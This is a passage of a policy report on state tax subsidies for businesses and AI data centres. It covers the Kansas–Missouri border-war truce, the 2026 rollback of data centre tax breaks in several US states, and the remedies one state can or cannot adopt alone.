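Missouri passed a law that would take effect only if Kansas reciprocated, and Kansas's new governor, Laura Kelly, signed an executive order. According to *Governor Parson Signs Bill to End the Missouri-Kansas Border War*, from the Missouri Governor's Office, the law covered moves between three counties in Kansas and four in Missouri. It left cities and counties free to offer their own tax breaks. The Southeast Missourian reported that Kelly threatened to end the deal if Missouri's local governments didn't limit theirs.

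The truce seems to have reduced poaching at first. KCUR's *Kansas City, Missouri, pulls out of ‘border war’ truce* (2025) reports that economists in the region believed it was working for some time. Route Fifty's *Kansas v. Missouri stadium battle shows how states are reigniting border wars* (2024) quotes Marc Joffe of the Cato Institute, who saw "encouraging results". Neither source gives a count of moves after 2019, so the size of the effect is unknown.

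In 2024 Kansas offered to pay up to 70 per cent of the cost of new stadiums for two Missouri sports teams, and officials in both states argued that the truce had never covered sport. Missouri's law expired in August 2025, and Kansas City, Missouri, withdrew its consent the following month. That December the Chiefs football team announced that it would move to Kansas.

The insurance broker Lockton is also moving about 1,500 jobs from Missouri to Kansas and adding about 500. Tuohey's *The Border War Truce's Predictable (and Predicted) Problem* describes a $125 million package from Kansas, while the Johnson County Post's *Chiefs, Lockton deals signal crumbling of 'border war' truce* reports $150 million from the city of Leawood. Kelly defended the deal by saying that Kansas pays only for new jobs. Tuohey had warned in 2019 that a company could use a small expansion to get money for a move.

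Neighbouring states that compete for data centres fit Kim's conditions for a worthwhile truce fairly well, since a company can often build on either side of the border and the host state keeps most of the tax. But copying the Kansas–Missouri truce would do little, because that truce limited payments for moving existing jobs, and most AI data centres are new.

### The American retreat of 2026

In 2026 several American states cut their tax breaks for data centres without any agreement between them. Legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills to repeal or restrict them, and eight states passed one, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Only Maine repealed its tax breaks entirely. *Multistate Monitor — States diverge on data center tax incentives* (Leddy, 2026) reports that Maine's law applies to data centres that open from August 2026.

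Governors acted faster than legislatures. The governors of Ohio, Illinois and Massachusetts paused their states' subsidy programmes, and Nebraska's governor closed the state's main business incentives to data centres. Arizona's budget bars new applications until the end of June 2029, according to MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation. The Daily Signal's *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech* reports that New Jersey cancelled the unspent half of a $500 million tax credit fund in August.

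The largest hosts mostly kept their exemptions.

| State | What critics of the tax break sought | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Repeal | Exemption kept, with a new duty to report energy and water use |
| Virginia | Repeal, backed by the state Senate | Exemption kept, with a new tax on data centres' electricity |
| North Carolina | Governor wanted all breaks for large sites gone by 2032 | July budget deal dropped the electricity break and kept at least two others |
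| Texas | Governor has pledged to work for repeal in 2027 | Exemption kept while legislators hold hearings |
| Washington | Governor proposed ending the last exemption | Awaiting a vote by the legislature |

Pennsylvania came close to repealing its tax exemption for data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. state lawmakers found common ground on this data center policy* (2026) reports that 197 of 202 House members and 44 of 50 senators voted for bills that would have ended it. But the two chambers voted for different bills and never agreed on one. Katie Muth, a senator who had opposed the exemption from the start, suspected that many colleagues voted for "show, so everybody can send out mailers". The July budget kept the exemption, which will cost the state about $2 billion by mid-2031 (Huangpu, 2026, *Lawmakers up transparency for data centers, leave $2B tax exemption untouched*). On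 2 November, *What to know about Pennsylvania’s data center tax exemption* (Liber, Ramm and colleagues, 2026) still described repeal as only possible.

In Virginia, the dispute almost shut down the state government. The compromise charges data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026, up to $600 million a year, according to *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk* (Andrews, 2026). The state returns anything above that to the operators. The industry reaches the cap at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the amount 6.2 gigawatts of data centres would use running constantly at full load. Growth beyond that point raises no more money from the tax but still increases the cost of the exemption. State finance staff expect the exemption to cost $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, so the tax recovers less than half of it.

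A 100-megawatt site at full load would pay $9.6 million a year in tax. With the Carnegie model's discount rate and closing value, the tax, if permanent, would cost the site about $119 million over its life, roughly a third of what typical state tax incentives are worth to it. Virginia is therefore still subsidising data centres, but less generously than before.

North Carolina's deal was smaller. The electricity break it targeted costs the state about $20 million a year, according to *North Carolina budget deal would trim but not eliminate data center tax* (Skibell, 2026).

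Besides its tax measures, Washington governor Bob Ferguson's plan would make developers bear the cost of their power and bar public agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements about data centres, Robinson reports. A coalition of more than 100 groups called it too weak, while a Republican senator called it a "flashy neon sign" telling business to stay away.

### Why hosts withdrew

The tax breaks became far more expensive than legislators had expected, and some states discovered that they didn't know what they were getting in return. At a hearing in July, Texas officials told senators that they had audited only 20 of the 138 data centres that qualified for the state's exemption, The Texas Tribune reported. Six had broken the terms and will have to repay the tax, including at least four that had not created the required jobs. Most of the data centres had not yet been checked, because companies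 receive the exemption immediately but have five years to meet the conditions.

Voters also blamed data centres for rising power bills. Texas governor Greg Abbott told regulators to make the companies pay for their own grid connections. In a national poll in March, 65 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 64 per cent of Pennsylvanians told pollsters in the spring that data centres were a problem.

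In the auction model, a host drops out when the price of a plant exceeds its value to the host. In Kim's terms, the political reward for winning a data centre shrank and in some places became a penalty. That reward had been the main obstacle to a truce in Kansas City. Once it disappears, hosts can stop bidding without a truce, but they can resume if voters change their minds, and a governor can end a pause as easily as it began.

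### Did builders go elsewhere?

Nobody has yet shown that developers left the states that cut their subsidies. Most of the cuts are only months old, and a large site takes about two years to open. The industry warns that developers will look elsewhere, according to E&E News, but it has reason to say so whether or not it is true. By late July 2026, Texas had approved 59 more data centres for its exemption that year and expected about ten more each month. Some companies may be hurrying to qualify before a repeal.

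Kentucky looks most like a state that gained from its neighbours' retreat, but it was not responding to that retreat. It created a sales tax exemption in 2024 and widened it in 2025, making its offer before neighbouring Ohio paused its own. Mark Sommer, a Kentucky tax lawyer, told Leddy that "dozens" of data centres were coming, but he also credits the state's power grid, roads and airports. Kentucky even taxes data centres' electricity, which Texas does not.

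Bloomberg Tax's *States Target Data Center Tax Breaks With Rollbacks, Guardrails* (2026) reported in February that three other states, South Dakota, Colorado and New Hampshire, had created incentives with conditions meant to protect communities. Colorado's legislature was still weighing competing bills in the spring, so some of these may only have been proposals. There is no sign so far of a general rise in offers from states hoping to win projects that others turned away.

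The pauses mostly affect new applicants. Companies that already qualify can often keep buying servers tax-free for decades, so states will continue to lose revenue from them. This also gives a builder with an existing site a reason to expand there instead of moving.

### Which remedies can one host adopt alone?

| Remedy | Can one host adopt it alone? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes | Does not limit the offer |
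| Caps and expiry dates | Yes | Builders may prefer a host without them |
| Regional compact | No | Members can leave, and outsiders can undercut it |
| Federal bar | No, Congress must act | Hosts may switch to other kinds of help |
| Security or safety conditions | Yes | Someone has to inspect |
| Joint minimum tax on AI compute | No, though one host can start | Outsiders can attract new sites |

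Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Pennsylvania's new law requires sites above 10 megawatts to report their energy and water use or pay $10,000 a day, according to the Altoona Mirror (2026), but it does not require them to publish their tax savings. Hardy reports that Good Jobs First wants every state to disclose its full losses, including those of local governments. Publishing offers should strengthen a host's bargaining position by letting it check what a company says about rival offers.

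A cap can limit the damage from a mistaken subsidy. New Jersey's fund had a fixed size, so the state could stop halfway, after committing $250 million. An uncapped exemption has no such stopping point. In the earlier example of a $10 billion data centre, exempting only the first set of servers would reduce the lost tax revenue from $1.68 billion to $420 million. Alabama tightened its time limits in 2026, and New York considered a cap on what a single project could receive.

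Good Jobs First goes further and wants states to disqualify data centres from these tax breaks. AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Limit Corporate Tax Exemptions* also proposes repealing or limiting local property tax abatements and exemptions on power purchases. Any state can do this alone, as Maine largely did. A state that did so would lose some of the sites that depend on its exemption, but Georgia, where an estimated 30 per cent do, would collect tax from the other 70 per cent.

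Legislators have also proposed a compact in which states agree not to poach companies from each other with special incentives. By 2023, according to Kim, 15 states had introduced bills to join, and one had passed a bill. A compact on data centres would also have to cover new sites and automatic exemptions. An earlier pact in the New York area, signed in 1991, never got beyond a statement of shared goals.

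Congress could bar the subsidies or tax companies on what they receive. A tax would work like EU repayment, because the company would lose the benefit whatever the host had promised. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down an Ohio tax credit for unfairly favouring investment within the state, but two years later the Supreme Court dismissed the case because the taxpayers who brought it had no right to sue. Whether such credits are lawful remains unsettled, and Congress has shown little interest in resolving the question.

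A state that keeps its tax break can attach conditions to it. Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro wants to reserve the exemption for data centres that meet environmental and transparency standards. A state could also make the exemption conditional on security. In the earlier example, extra guards cost a site about $37 million over its life, while a typical package of state tax incentives is worth $338 million, so most companies would accept the condition. A state that repeals its exemption can no longer offer this incentive and would have to write the rule into law instead. Either way, the state needs inspectors, and Texas had not checked most of its data centres even for jobs and floor space.

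A joint tax on AI could take two forms. Governments could all charge at least a minimum rate on chips or on data centres' electricity. Virginia has started doing this alone, but it has unusual advantages as a host, and a poorer state that charged the same rate might lose new sites. If all states charged the same rate, none could undercut the others, although some sites could still go abroad. Governments could instead tax AI services where the customers live. One country can do that alone, but it risks American retaliation. Canada dropped a similar tax on digital services in 2025 to keep trade talks with Washington going.

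### The case against restraint

Slattery estimates that a ban on subsidies would help states that are already attractive, such as Virginia and Texas, while many states in the Midwest and the South would lose. Kim similarly argues that the poorer of two neighbouring states gains less from a truce because it has more companies to win than to lose. The richer state would have to share the savings to persuade it, but no state has a reliable way to promise that.

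Rich hosts also have advantages that aren't usually counted as subsidies, such as fibre networks, a strong grid, nearby suppliers and officials who can issue permits quickly. These would matter more if tax breaks disappeared. Poor regions have benefits to compete for. Sommer estimates that a 3 per cent local tax on the electricity used by a 650-megawatt data centre could more than double funding per pupil in one of Kentucky's smallest school districts. At $50 a megawatt-hour and his assumed 90 per cent load, the tax would raise about $7.7 million a year.

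EU rules try to meet this objection by letting governments subsidise more in poorer regions. They can cover up to half the cost of an ordinary investment in the poorest regions, and little or nothing in most rich ones. In *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019) used changes in the EU's map of eligible areas to measure the effect of this aid in Britain. Raising an area's maximum subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing employment there by about 10 per cent. The whole effect came from smaller companies, while large ones took the money without expanding. This suggests that poor regions would lose less from a limit on subsidies to hyperscalers than from a ban on all subsidies.

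Weak limits on subsidies don't necessarily help poor regions, because a race without limits favours the governments with the most money. When the European Commission relaxed its state aid rules after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Germany and France accounted for about three-quarters of the aid it had approved by early 2023.

Some critics argue that there is nothing to restrain. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues, as Michel does, that exempting business equipment is ordinary sales tax treatment. A state could meet this objection by exempting every company's equipment, but that would cost much more.

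Businesses also object when a state changes its terms after they have invested. Pennsylvania's chamber of commerce warned legislators that repeal would show investors that the state was willing to "change the rules after the fact". A pause on new applications avoids this problem, but it leaves the revenue from existing sites uncollected. Virginia's power tax applies to existing sites, and the industry has already said it will damage the state's reputation as a reliable partner.
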